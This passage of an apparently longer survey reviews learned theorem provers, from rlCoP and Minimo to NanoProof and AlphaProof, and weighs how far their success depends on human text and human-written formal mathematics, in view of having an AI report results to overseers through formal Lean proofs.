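For rlCoP, Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving*, began by weakening an existing prover, leanCoP, whose core fits into seven lines of code. It works by contradiction, adding the negation of the theorem to the axioms and trying to reach a contradiction on every branch of the argument. They removed the rule that made it try short proofs before long ones, so that it chose among legal steps at random. They then added the kind of tree search that Go programs use. Before committing to a step, rlCoP makes 2,000 trial runs, and at each point in a run it takes the step with the highest score:

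w/n + c · p · √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of times the search has tried the step, w is the total reward from those tries, N is the number of visits to the current position, p is the policy's probability for the step, and c is a constant. The first term is larger for steps that have gone well so far, and the second is larger for steps to which the policy gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried.

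After each round, the policy learned from the steps the search had favoured, and the value learned from whether each attempt had ended in a proof. Both used decision trees, which Kaliszyk and colleagues found to be as good as neural networks and faster, but the trees needed hand-designed features of the formulas.

The problems came from the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant. The prover practised on 29,272 of them, and the researchers tested it on another 3,252, with a limit of 200,000 steps per problem. The random version proved 431 test problems, tree search without learning proved 804, the version with the human-designed search order proved 1,143, and the trained prover proved 1,624. The comparison is by steps rather than time, and the trained prover took about four times as long per step.

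Existing automatic provers had already solved all the problems, so rlCoP was likely to find rewards. *TacticZero*, by Wu, Walder and colleagues (2021), applied reinforcement learning to the tactic-based proof assistant HOL4. It learned which tactics to use and what arguments to give them, and it could abandon one line of proof and return to a more promising one. On unseen problems, it outperformed the automatic provers already available in HOL4. As Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, both systems still practised on problems written by people.

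### Learning which theorems to cite

A proof step in a large library usually cites earlier theorems, called premises. In HOL Light, the proof assistant whose statements Rabe and colleagues used, an average step has about 10,000 premises available. Bansal, Szegedy and colleagues asked in *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation* (2019) whether a prover could learn which premises to cite without seeing any human proofs.

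Reinforcement learning alone mostly did not work. An untrained network cites the wrong theorems, so it proves very little and has very little to learn from. Bansal and colleagues therefore added some premises that the network had not chosen. They found these with a standard search-engine technique, which looks for theorems that share symbols with the goal and weights each symbol by log(N/m), where N is the number of theorems in the library and m is the number that contain the symbol. A shared rare symbol thus counts for much more than a shared equals sign.

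Most of the added premises were irrelevant, but tactics can still work with a few irrelevant premises. One common tactic succeeded in 97 percent of tests with four random extra premises, but in only 6 percent with 32. After each successful proof, the program removed premises one at a time to see which the proof needed. It then used the unnecessary ones as examples of what not to cite.

The table gives the share of 3,225 held-back theorems that each version proved.

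| | No added premises | Added premises |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from human proofs and its own | 59.5% | 59.9% |
| Learned only from its own proofs | 7.0% | 56.3% |

Without human proofs, the added premises raised the score by 49 percentage points. With those premises, adding human proofs raised it by less than 4 more. An earlier network that only imitated human proofs reached about 50 percent. Human proofs apparently helped mainly by getting the learning started, and a simple rule about shared symbols did that nearly as well.

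The theorems cover fields such as topology, complex analysis and measure theory, so this is better evidence than Olympiad geometry for premise 3, that provers without human language can be strong. But the prover relied on human mathematics. People wrote the tactics, the definitions and the 10,214 theorems it practised on. They also ordered the library, and the prover could cite everything that came before the theorem it was trying to prove. Many hard theorems can be proved in a few steps once somebody has stated the right lemmas.

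### Inventing a statement to prove by induction

Sometimes no existing theorem is enough, and the prover has to come up with a new statement. This is common in proofs by induction, which show that a claim holds for 0 and that, whenever it holds for x, it also holds for x + 1. The claim that works for induction is often different from the one to be proved.

Gauthier and Urban (2025), in *Learning Conjecturing from Scratch*, studied 16,197 problems of this kind. Each asks for a proof that two programs compute the same sequence from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. One program for the triangular numbers 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 adds up the numbers from 1 to x in a loop. Another computes (x² + x)/2 directly. If S(x) stands for the result of the loop, a useful statement is

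x² + x = 2 · S(x).

Both sides are 0 when x is 0. When x increases by 1, the left side grows by 2x + 2 and the right side by 2(x + 1), which is the same amount. The statement therefore holds for every x, and halving both sides gives the result.

The system started with random statements in a small formal grammar and discarded those that failed on small numbers. It passed the rest to Z3, an automatic solver, which had a fifth of a second to complete each proof. This solved 2,506 problems. Gauthier and Urban then trained a small network on the successes, using a design from machine translation to turn problems into statements that might help to prove them. The system tried these statements, added the new successes to the training data, and repeated the process for three months.

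The learning system eventually solved 5,565 problems. Three leading automatic provers together had solved 2,265 in a minute each, and adding induction rules designed by hand raised the total to 5,079. The learning system solved 1,272 problems that none of these methods had solved. Some of its inventions were general. One, which related the difference between successive terms of one sequence to the terms of another, appeared in a single solution at first and in 31 nine rounds later.

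Gauthier and Urban call this conjecturing from scratch, and the network had seen no human text. But it invented every statement for a problem it had been given, about sequences that people had thought worth collecting. The proofs also depend on Z3, a far larger program than a kernel like Lean's.

### Minimo: starting from the axioms

Poesia and colleagues went further with Minimo, a system that receives only the axioms of a field and sets its own problems. They tested it in propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if"), arithmetic, and group theory, a basic part of abstract algebra. One small network proposes conjectures and also serves as the policy and value function when the system tries to prove them.

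The network's weights start out random, so if it could print any symbol, it would almost never produce a meaningful statement. Minimo therefore uses a program that works out, at each point, what type of expression must come next and lets the network choose only among symbols that could begin one. After "2 + 1 =", for example, the next expression must be a number, so the network can write 0, 3 or something longer, but not a second equals sign. Every completed conjecture is therefore well formed, though it may be false. Fewer than 10 percent of attempts run past the limit of 150 symbols, and Minimo discards those.

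Minimo makes 200 conjectures in each round and uses tree search to look for a proof of each. Its formal language, Peano, lists the legal steps at every point, so the network only has to rank them. In an early round, it proves 10 to 20 percent of its conjectures. Some of the others are false, and some are true but too hard.

Minimo learns from these failures by relabeling them. Suppose it tries to prove that 2 + 1 = 0. It will fail, but along the way it may derive 2 + 1 = 3. Minimo then deletes any steps not needed to derive 2 + 1 = 3 and treats the rest as a successful proof of that statement. A single failed search can yield hundreds of true statements. Minimo uses them to train the prover and also gives them to the conjecturer as examples of true statements.

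The conjecturer also has to learn what is difficult. Minimo measures a theorem's difficulty by how improbable its proof is under the current policy. It labels the hardest tenth of each batch "hard" and the easiest half "trivial", and during training it prompts the network to generate hard ones. As the prover improves, a conjecture has to be harder to be labelled "hard". When Poesia and colleagues turned relabelling off, this method stopped working in all three fields, and the conjectures that Minimo could prove became easy.

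After five rounds, the average proof of a conjecture in group theory had grown from 2.67 steps to about 5, and the longest from 4 to 9. The longest proof in propositional logic grew from 5 steps to 11. Poesia and colleagues also tested Minimo on theorems it had not generated, using 35 theorems of propositional logic from a textbook by Stephen Kleene and 10 levels of the Natural Number Game, which teaches beginners to use Lean. Minimo proved more from each set as training went on. Only the final version proved that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which requires induction on m rather than n.

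These are small results, and Poesia and colleagues explain what limits them. Minimo never reuses a theorem it has proved, so every proof has to go back to the axioms, and a proof without lemmas can be exponentially longer than one with them. The easiest way for it to make a conjecture harder is to make it longer. In group theory, where e is the element that leaves everything unchanged, the final round's longest proof was for this statement:

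if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))).

The proof takes nine steps, but the statement says little more than that multiplying by e changes nothing.

### A prover that builds its own library

In *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, Ota, Osa and Harada (2026) let an agent keep its lemmas. The agent works only in propositional logic, with three axioms and one rule, which derives Y from X and X → Y. Even A → A takes five steps, because the agent has to write down three axioms and apply the rule twice. Like Minimo, it treats any theorem it reaches as if that had been the goal.

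At the end of each round of training, the program selects theorems to keep as lemmas, giving priority to those that are not special cases of others and that are hard for the network to prove again. The agent can then apply each lemma in a single step. After six rounds, the program had 38 lemmas and had discovered tens of thousands of theorems, which covered 30 percent of a set of 30 problems from Kleene's textbook.

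GPT-5, a language model trained on vast amounts of text, solved about 23 percent of the same problems at its highest reasoning setting. It had one attempt at each, while the agent took over a million steps in every round, so the comparison is weak evidence of which is the better prover. GPT-5 solved more problems when Ota and colleagues gave it the agent's lemmas, so the agent had found something useful to a very different system. The lemmas are still a modest achievement as mathematics, because a truth table can settle any statement in propositional logic.

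### Why the method that worked for Go stalls

Researchers often compare such provers with Google DeepMind's Go programs. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned by imitating human games. A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by playing against itself and beat that version by 100 games to 0. AlphaZero then learned chess and shogi, the Japanese form of chess, in the same way. If mathematics is similar, the first successful provers will learn from human text, and later ones will do better without it.

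But a prover can have far more choices at each step than a Go player, who never has more than 361 places to play. A proof step can cite any of thousands of theorems or introduce any expression, such as the 4 + 1 in the proof of 3 + 2 = 5. Minimo avoids this problem by working in tiny theories. Its method lists every legal step, which Poesia and colleagues expect to become too slow with a large library.

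Rewards are also much rarer in theorem proving than in Go. Two players who place stones at random will still finish a game, and one of them will win. A random search for a proof usually finds nothing, and that failure doesn't show whether the statement was false or just hard. Bansal and colleagues' prover had this problem when it stuck at 7 percent. Relabelling rewards the prover for whatever the search reached, but that may have little to do with the original goal.

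Self-play in Go also keeps practice at the right difficulty, because the opponent is always about as good as the player. In mathematics, something has to choose which statements to practice on, and nothing in the axioms shows which ones are worth proving.

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, work out when a conjecturer can keep a prover improving. They imagine all theorems as points in a network, with a link between two theorems if any prover of the kind under study would be about equally likely to prove either. Training starts from some theorems with known proofs. In each round, the conjecturer moves from known theorems to randomly chosen neighbours, the prover tries to prove these, and the successes become the next training set. Under their assumptions, the number of theorems the prover can prove after t rounds is, with high probability,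 at least a constant times

((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))²ᵗ.

ε is the share of its training theorems that the prover may fail to learn, and κ measures how badly bottlenecks restrict the network. For any finite group of theorems, at least a fraction 1/κ of their links must lead out of the group. If κ is 2, at least half the links lead out. With ε at 5 percent, the guaranteed number then grows by about 18 percent a round. If κ is 5, the formula guarantees growth only when ε is below 2 percent. If the theorems formed one long line, only two links would lead out of any stretch, however long, so no value of κ would work and the guarantee would disappear.

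The result depends heavily on assuming that the conjecturer can find a theorem's neighbours. In practice, much of the difficulty is finding new statements that are just within reach. A growing number of theorems also doesn't mean that the theorems are good. Chen and Li point out that a prover could fill its list with ever more complicated arithmetic, and they see Minimo's long conjectures as an example of this. Another self-play system, STP, builds on pretrained language models and still needs hand-made filters to remove inelegant conjectures.

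Chen and Li propose rewarding variety. Suppose two provers can each prove six theorems, but the first prover's are close together and the second's are spread across two areas. The second prover has more unproved theorems within a link or two of those it can prove, so Chen and Li count its knowledge as more diverse, and they design a conjecturer to increase this diversity. This should reduce repetition, but a wide range of dull theorems would also score well. A human library records which statements mathematicians found useful enough to keep, and neither measure captures this.

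This matters less for reporting than for training. An overseer with a question already has a statement in mind, so the AI doesn't need to choose one. But the AI still needs good practice problems to become strong enough to prove the statement.

### NanoProof: a small prover that starts from text

*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a prover that falls between these systems and the large ones. Its network has a billion parameters and starts from random weights, whereas most recent provers adapt an existing language model. Its search method follows AlphaProof's. But its training still begins with human text, 10 billion tokens of mathematical writing and code from the web, which is about a thirtieth of what AlphaProof's network was trained on.

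The network then learns from 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib, Lean's human-written library. Kripner and Straka broke complicated tactics into simple ones and labelled each step with its distance from the end of the proof. Finally, the prover practises by reinforcement learning on about 97,000 problems that other researchers had translated automatically into Lean. AlphaProof also practises on automatically translated problems, so neither system needs a conjecturer.

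Kripner and Straka tested NanoProof on miniF2F, a standard set of problems from mathematical olympiads and undergraduate courses. With 16 attempts per problem, it proved 50.8 percent of the test half. It used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power. It also did better than two earlier provers of the same type, though they had used more computing power than it did. Provers based on large language models do much better, and the best has solved nearly all of miniF2F.

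Kripner and Straka did not train a version of NanoProof without the 10 billion tokens of text, so how much its score depends on them is unknown. They say they lacked the computing power for proper tests of this kind, and the only component they tested by removing it was a method for making the suggested tactics more varied. They also tried adding a stage of training on Lean code from public repositories, which brought no improvement. They consider some training on human data necessary before reinforcement learning can begin, because writing valid and varied tactics is hard. That is a plausible reason for training the network on Lean proofs, but it doesn't establish that the network also needs training on prose.

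### Is human text a shortcut or a necessity?

The experiments that removed human data mostly suggest that it helps provers learn faster but isn't essential. Bansal and colleagues' prover lost less than 4 percentage points without human proofs, provided it had another way to find relevant premises. AlphaGeometry 2's network did equally well without human text. GPT-f did worse without it, but had far less formal data. In each case, the human data seems to have helped the network produce sensible steps before it had earned many rewards, and other sources of such steps could largely replace it.

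The evidence that provers need something beyond axioms is limited by the small scale of the experiments. Systems starting from axioms alone have so far proved only short textbook theorems, while the more capable ones all borrowed something. But Minimo made only 1,000 conjectures in five rounds, while AlphaGo Zero played nearly five million games. Self-play would also have looked hopeless in Go if training had stopped after 1,000 games.

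Two of the more capable systems, rlCoP and Bansal and colleagues' prover, used formal statements that people had chosen. For Bansal and colleagues' prover, people had also arranged the statements so that each could build on earlier ones. A system can use such statements without reading English. Doing without human prose therefore looks considerably easier than doing without human mathematics, and a formal output channel requires only doing without the prose. The provers in this section support premise 2 well beyond geometry. They support premise 3 less strongly, since proving the next theorem in a well-ordered library is easier than proving one when nobody has arranged the results leading up to it.

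A direct test would be to retrain NanoProof without the web text and compare the scores. Kripner and Straka have released all the code and data. The training before reinforcement learning took about 16 hours on four GPUs, and the reinforcement learning took another 45 hours on similar hardware.

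## AlphaProof: what search learned and what language models supplied

NanoProof's search method comes from AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's much larger prover. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five of the 609 contestants solved. It combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's learning method, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Hubert and colleagues published the full design in November 2025.

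AlphaProof is relevant to premise 3, that provers without human language can be strong, because it works across algebra, number theory and calculus and searches for proofs in Lean. But language models helped train and run it. Its scores support premise 3 only if it could have achieved them without that help.

### A cost of one per tactic

AlphaProof treats each proof as a single-player game. The position is Lean's current list of known facts and open goals, and each move is a single tactic. The network reads positions and writes tactics as text. Lean either rejects the tactic or returns a new position, and the game ends when no goals remain or the computing budget runs out. Every tactic lowers the score by one point, so shorter proofs score higher.

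When a tactic splits a goal into several, AlphaProof counts only the longest branch. The proof of `P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P` in the first section used four tactics, two before the split and one to close each of the two remaining goals. Its longest branch has three tactics, so the proof scores −3 instead of −4. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that adding up all the tactics would be more natural, but they chose the longest branch because it encourages the prover to split a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

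To work on the parts separately, the program copies the Lean state for each and fills the other gaps with a temporary axiom. The finished proof must not use this axiom, so the standard Lean program checks the whole file at the end, and another command confirms that the proof relies only on the three axioms Lean users normally accept.

The number of tactics is a rough measure of a proof's length, because one tactic can do a great deal. Problem 2 from the 2020 Olympiad gives four numbers with a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and a + b + c + d = 1, and asks for a proof that

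(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ < 1.

AlphaProof's proof has two main tactics. The first cites Mathlib's weighted inequality between geometric and arithmetic means, which gives aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d². The proof then only needs to show that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)(a² + b² + c² + d²) < 1. The second tactic passes this inequality to `nlinarith`, an automatic procedure that multiplies and adds known inequalities, and gives it some cubes, such as (a − b)³, as hints.

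Training can exploit this. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an open prover modelled on AlphaProof, with the same penalty per tactic, and compares its proofs of 151 problems that it solved both before and after reinforcement learning. The average proof shrank from 21.7 tactics to 5.2, but the typical tactic grew from 19 characters to 66 and took Lean more than three times as long to run. The prover had partly learned to pack more work into each tactic. AlphaProof has a partial safeguard: when two tactics lead to the same position, it keeps one, preferring shorter tactics that run faster.

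### How the search chooses

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. One part reads the Lean state, a second writes six possible tactics, and a third estimates how many steps remain.

The search builds a tree with the original theorem at its root. Each simulation follows promising tactics down the tree until it reaches an unexplored position. The network suggests tactics there and estimates the number of steps remaining, Lean runs the tactics, and the program passes the estimate back up the path. AlphaProof keeps a single tree for the whole attempt and can return to any part of it, whereas rlCoP commits to a step after 2,000 trial runs.

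At each position, the search picks the tactic with the highest score:

Q + c · p · √N / (n + 1)

As in rlCoP's formula, n is the number of times the search has tried a tactic, N is the total for all tactics at that position, p is a weight from the policy, and the second term favours rarely tried tactics. The factor c grows slowly with N and equals 0.001 + ln((N + 3,201)/3,200) in AlphaProof's settings.

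The first term depends on the estimated value V, which is minus the number of steps left, including the tactic itself:

Q = γ^(−V−1), with γ = 0.99.

The exponent is therefore the number of steps left after the tactic. Q is 1 if the tactic finishes the proof, and each remaining step multiplies it by 0.99.

Suppose that the search has visited a goal 100 times and has three tactics to choose from. Tactic A leaves one goal, which should take six more steps. Tactic B leaves two goals, one that should take two steps and one that should take nine. Tactic C also leaves two goals, which should take five steps each. Suppose also that the three weights p are each 1/3. With N = 100, c is about 0.032 and the second term is 0.107/(n + 1).

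| Tactic | Steps on the longest branch afterwards | Q | Times tried (n) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.941 | 39 | 0.944 |
| B | 9 | 0.914 | 1 | 0.967 |
| C | 5 | 0.951 | 60 | 0.953 |

C has a higher Q than A, although C leaves ten steps of work in total and A leaves six. B has the lowest Q, but the search visits it next because it has tried B only once.

Tactic B leads to what Hubert and colleagues call an AND node, because the prover must solve both subgoals. Here the search replaces Q with 1 − Q. Choosing a subgoal doesn't count as a proof step, so the two-step subgoal has V = −2 and 1 − Q = 0.010, while the nine-step subgoal has V = −9 and 1 − Q = 0.077. The search therefore favours the harder subgoal, although a term that favours rarely tried subgoals can still send it to the easier one. Favouring the harder subgoal makes sense because proving the easier one doesn't help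 if the harder one turns out to be impossible.

Suppose the search now tries a tactic on the nine-step subgoal and reaches a point that should take three more steps, for a total of four by this route. Wang and colleagues average the old and new estimates, which gives 6.5. This is still the longer branch, so B's estimate falls from nine steps to 6.5 and its Q rises to 0.937. With two visits, B's score is 0.973, and the search stays with B. If the visit had left the estimate at nine, B's score would have dropped to 0.950, and the search would have gone back to C.

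The policy has little effect on this choice once the tactics are in the tree. According to Hubert and colleagues, AlphaProof raises each tactic's probability to the power 1/200, so a tactic that the network considers 100 times as likely as another gets only about 2 percent more weight. The policy matters far more when it proposes tactics. With the published settings, a position gets a second batch of six tactics only after about 2,150 visits, and most positions never reach that number.

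The value estimates may also matter less than the formula suggests. When Wang and colleagues replaced all of their network's estimates with zero, their prover solved 193 of the 244 miniF2F test problems instead of 195, and its proofs were about one step longer. But they allowed 32 searches per problem, with up to 8,192 simulations in each, so a poorly guided search had many chances to succeed. For GPT-f, by contrast, learning to estimate values had brought most of the gain from repeated training. Hubert and colleagues do not report testing AlphaProof with its value estimates set to zero.

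### Learning by proving and disproving

AlphaProof's network first learned to predict code and mathematical text, then learned to imitate steps from human proofs in Mathlib, and finally practised on about 80 million formal problems. A language model had translated nearly all of these from about a million problems written in ordinary prose.

In the last stage, a program assigns problems to many copies of the prover. Half the assignments are to prove the statement, and half are to disprove it, or prove that it is false. Disproofs let AlphaProof learn from bad translations. Suppose a problem is to prove that x + 1/x ≥ 2 for every positive number x, and the translator leaves out "positive". The new statement is false, because x = −1 gives −2. AlphaProof can disprove it, and the tactics that work may help with other problems.

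The program also controls the difficulty, as self-play does in Go. It gives priority to problems that are new or that the prover has solved in some recent attempts but not others. If the prover keeps failing at a problem, the program gives it a tenth of the normal priority. If the prover has proved it twelve times in a row, the priority falls to a thousandth. The program never assigns a disproved problem again. The first attempt at a problem gets 250 simulations, and each failure raises the allowance by 17 percent, up to 16,000.

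Only successful proofs and disproofs become training data. The policy learns to predict the tactics they used, and the value function learns to predict how many steps remained at each point. A tenth of each training batch still consists of human proofs from Mathlib.

This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, where a TPU-day is one day of work by a single TPU, Google's chip for running neural networks. By the end, AlphaProof could solve about 30 percent of past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations each, while early versions could not reach that level even with vastly more search. The network had learned much of what the search had discovered and now proposed good tactics immediately.

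Wang and colleagues found the same pattern at a smaller scale. Reinforcement learning raised their prover's score on miniF2F from 62.3 to 79.9 percent. The final version solved 188 problems with 512 simulations per search, and only seven more with sixteen times as many simulations.

### Training again for a single problem

When ordinary search doesn't solve a problem, AlphaProof runs the same training loop again, this time on variants of that problem. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning because it happens after AlphaProof receives the problem.

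Gemini, Google's general language model, writes many of the variants. It receives the formal problem and a few examples from a collection of 791 problem-variant pairs, then writes simpler cases, generalisations, possible lemmas and analogous problems, all in Lean. A conventional program makes more variants by systematically changing assumptions and goals. The process feeds promising variants back to Gemini for up to 15 rounds and produces hundreds of thousands of valid statements for each problem.

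A simpler variant of the 2020 inequality above might have two numbers instead of four. Another variant might drop the condition that a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d. The inequality is then false, because if d is close to 1 and the others are tiny, the left side is close to 4. In disproving it, AlphaProof would practise on expressions very similar to the original problem's.

A specialised copy of the network trains on these variants and keeps retrying the original problem, stopping once it finds a proof. Students are often told to try an easier version of a problem first. This method is similar, but the prover works through many thousands of versions and updates its weights as it goes.

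### Results

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on three sets of problems that people had written in Lean: a corrected version of the miniF2F test problems, 258 past Olympiad problems excluding geometry, and 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. The budgets in the table are averages per problem and do not include the main training.

| Method and budget | miniF2F | Olympiad | Putnam |
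|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The best earlier system in the comparison, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, had solved 5.3 percent of the same Putnam problems. AlphaProof solved more than five times as many, using two TPU-minutes per problem.

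At the highest budget of 500 TPU-days per problem, the 258 Olympiad problems come to 129,000 TPU-days, which is more than the main training took. This budget helped much more in some subjects than in others. With it, AlphaProof solved 75.7 percent of the number theory problems and 72.6 percent of the algebra problems, but only 20.3 percent of the combinatorics problems. In combinatorics, it had already solved 11.2 percent with two TPU-minutes per problem, so 360,000 times as much computing less than doubled its score.

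The 2024 Olympiad tested AlphaProof on problems that could not have been in its training data. The team stopped the main training and fixed the settings before the problems came out. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, and the team used AlphaGeometry 2 for the geometry problem.

AlphaProof solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, after two to three days of training on variants of each. It solved neither combinatorics problem. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who had chaired the problem selection committee, gave every solution full marks. Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. This score is comparable with students' scores only if one ignores the students' time limit of two sessions of four and a half hours.

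All three of AlphaProof's problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. Problem 1, for example, asked for all real numbers α with a certain property. Before anything can be proved in Lean, someone must fill in the answer to make a statement, such as "the numbers with this property are exactly the even integers". Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could also run Python programs, proposed 500 answers for each problem. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes per answer searching for a refutation. It eliminated 99 percent of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98 percent for Problem 2, but only 7 percent for Problem 6, the hardest.

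### What each use of language was for

The table lists what humans and language models contributed to AlphaProof. Some contributions helped state a result, others helped find a proof, and the rest only helped train the prover.

| Input | What it was for | Tested without it? |
|---|---|---|
| 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text | Training | No |
| 300,000 steps from human Lean proofs | Training | No |
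| 80 million formal problems, from 1 million in prose | Training | No |
| Variants, many of them by Gemini | Finding hard proofs | Partly |
| Candidate answers by Gemini | Stating results that include an answer | Not at the Olympiad |
| Formal statements by people | Stating every test result | No |

The researchers removed the Lean from the text in the first row, so AlphaProof learned Lean from the Mathlib proofs, which contained about 5 million tokens of tactics, and from its own practice. Hubert and colleagues regard the first-row text as essential, but they report no run without it.

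The text may have helped partly because Lean is full of abbreviated English. The theorem that AlphaProof cited for the 2020 inequality is called `Real.geom_mean_le_arith_mean4_weighted`. The network receives only the Lean state, with no list of relevant theorems, so it has to produce such names from memory. Someone who knows the mathematics and Mathlib's naming habits could almost guess this one. A network that had never processed mathematical writing could still learn it, but would need more practice because the name would be an arbitrary label.

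Tests on older provers give some idea of how much training on text helps. GPT-f gained about 3 percentage points when it trained on code and mathematical writing after general web pages, and Polu and Sutskever found that code alone accounted for about 2 of those points. *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (2021) found that a Lean prover did worse without training on web mathematics, but the version without it had still learned from general English. Neither result shows how much text helped AlphaProof, which went on to have far more formal practice than either of these provers.

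The human Lean proofs are a different kind of input because they contain mathematics but need no prose. The network learned from them how to write tactics that Lean accepts. Bansal and colleagues' prover did nearly as well without human proofs, but it chose its tactics from a list that people had written. AlphaProof has to write each tactic symbol by symbol, and an untrained network would almost never write a valid one. Minimo overcame a similar problem with a program that allows only symbols that can validly come next. A similar program might replace the human examples at the start of training, although Lean's tactic language is far larger than Minimo's.

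### The cost of translating problems

AlphaProof's developers used more computing power to translate practice problems than to teach the prover to solve them. Translation took about 100,000 TPU-days, compared with 80,000 for the main training. Learning from the Mathlib proofs took about ten TPU-days. These figures leave out the original training on text. They cover the whole project, during which the team repeatedly retranslated the same problems as its translator improved.

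At this rate, each of the 80 million formal problems took a little under two minutes on one chip. Each prose problem had about 80 formal versions. Making several versions raised the chance that at least one was right, and the wrong ones were often easy to prove or disprove.

The translator was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. People first translated about 2,500 problems for it to learn from and wrote out their reasoning for about 50 of them. Gemini then wrote explanations for more of the existing translations. Later, AlphaProof also helped to train the translator that supplied its problems. The translator attempted problems that already had a correct formal version, and AlphaProof tried to prove that the two versions were equivalent. Successful translations joined the training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples.

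This is the project's largest use of language, but it is also one of the easier ones to imagine replacing, because the prover was never given the original prose and needed only a varied supply of statements worth practising on. AlphaGeometry's random diagrams show that a program can supply enough problems in one narrow field. Nobody has shown that a program can do this for all the mathematics AlphaProof covers, and Minimo's dull conjectures about multiplying by e suggest that it may be difficult.

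A strong prover may need far fewer problems than AlphaProof had. Wang and colleagues used only about 25,000 for reinforcement learning, which took 60 GPU-days, and their prover still solved four fifths of miniF2F, though only 21 of 660 Putnam problems. Their method needs less data and compute than AlphaProof's, but it still starts from a general language model, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3.

They did replace one neural component with a hand-written rule. Unlike AlphaProof, their prover receives a list of relevant theorems at each step, chosen by a separate network based on a language model with 8 billion parameters. When they used one of Lean's built-in rules to choose the theorems instead, the prover solved 185 problems rather than 195, without retraining. This agrees with Bansal and colleagues' earlier result from matching symbols. It seems that a prover can largely do without a language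 model for finding relevant theorems.

### Language while the prover is running

Eric Wieser, a member of the AlphaProof team, confirmed in *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (2024), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, that AlphaProof searches in formal language. Many recent provers instead sketch an argument in prose before they write Lean. In the same discussion, the mathematician Kim Morrison inferred from the strange style of the proofs that the system was closer to "AlphaZero doing self play against Lean" than to Gemini imitating human proofs. That description fits the search well but leaves out where the practice problems came from. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a later prover with a similar tree search, whose network can also read an informal proof when one is available.

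Gemini did help during the search by writing variants, but their contribution is hard to measure from the published scores. Training on variants for 50 TPU-days raised the Olympiad score by 10.2 percentage points over a search of 12 TPU-hours, but it also used 100 times as much computing, and a longer search might have found some of the same proofs. Hubert and colleagues report that the quality and number of the variants affect the results, so the source of the variants probably matters. Still, every variant is a formal statement, and a program already wrote some of them, so a prover without language could in principle use variants from a program alone, if those were good enough.

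Candidate answers are closer to the result, because the answer becomes part of the formal statement. A prover can report that the solutions to Problem 1 are the even integers only if something has first suggested that answer. A program could do this without a language model by listing short formulas and discarding those that fail on small cases, much as Gauthier and Urban's system does with its conjectures. This would be easier for Problem 1 than for a problem whose answer is a complicated function.

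The benchmark scores probably depend little on Gemini's answers. In the sample problems that Hubert and colleagues printed, the formal statement already contains the answer. In one Putnam problem, for example, the prover has to show that an integral equals 3π/8, whereas human contestants had to find the value themselves. Including the answer makes the prover's task easier, but it also means the scores measure how well it proves statements when nobody has to guess an answer.

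The kernel can check a proof only against a formal statement. At the Olympiad, people wrote all five statements. Problem 5, in combinatorics, was the hardest to translate, and the experts failed to do it on the first day. In a side experiment, the Gemini translator correctly translated Problems 1, 2 and 6, the same three that AlphaProof solved. The team could have used those translations instead of human ones, but someone would still have had to confirm that they were right.

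When Google DeepMind first published AlphaProof's Olympiad proofs, they contained English comments written after the prover had finished. Wieser said that Lean experts had added them to help readers, though the comments might have looked like the prover's own explanations. Wieser (2025), in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, later explained that the journal article prints essentially the same proofs without the comments, so that they fit on the page. Lean ignores comments, so removing them does not affect whether it accepts the proofs.

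Readers don't have to trust any of this language to trust the finished proof. If Gemini suggests a wrong answer, AlphaProof may waste time on it, but the kernel will not accept a proof that the answer is right. If a variant is absurd or a practice problem is badly translated, the prover may learn less from it. The exception is the formal statement of the actual question, which has to be right.

Once trained, AlphaProof can work without Gemini. Given a formal statement that includes the answer, if the problem asks for one, it needs only Lean, its own network and the tree search. In this form it solved 43.7 percent of the Olympiad problems, using 12 TPU-hours on each. This is encouraging for a reporting channel, because the system doesn't need to read or write any English between receiving the statement and returning the proof. It is weaker evidence about an AI that has never learned from human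 text, since AlphaProof's network had been trained on those 300 billion tokens about 50 times over.

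## Language models that write formal proofs

Unlike AlphaProof, most of the stronger provers since then reason in prose before they write any Lean. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). Aarhus University, announcing another such system, notes that developers typically build the strongest systems around general models such as GPT Pro and Gemini Pro, whether the output is Lean or prose.

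These systems are the best evidence that an AI can report difficult mathematics in Lean. How far they support premise 3, that a prover without human language can be strong, depends on whether they could work without the prose.

### Step-by-step search with notes in English

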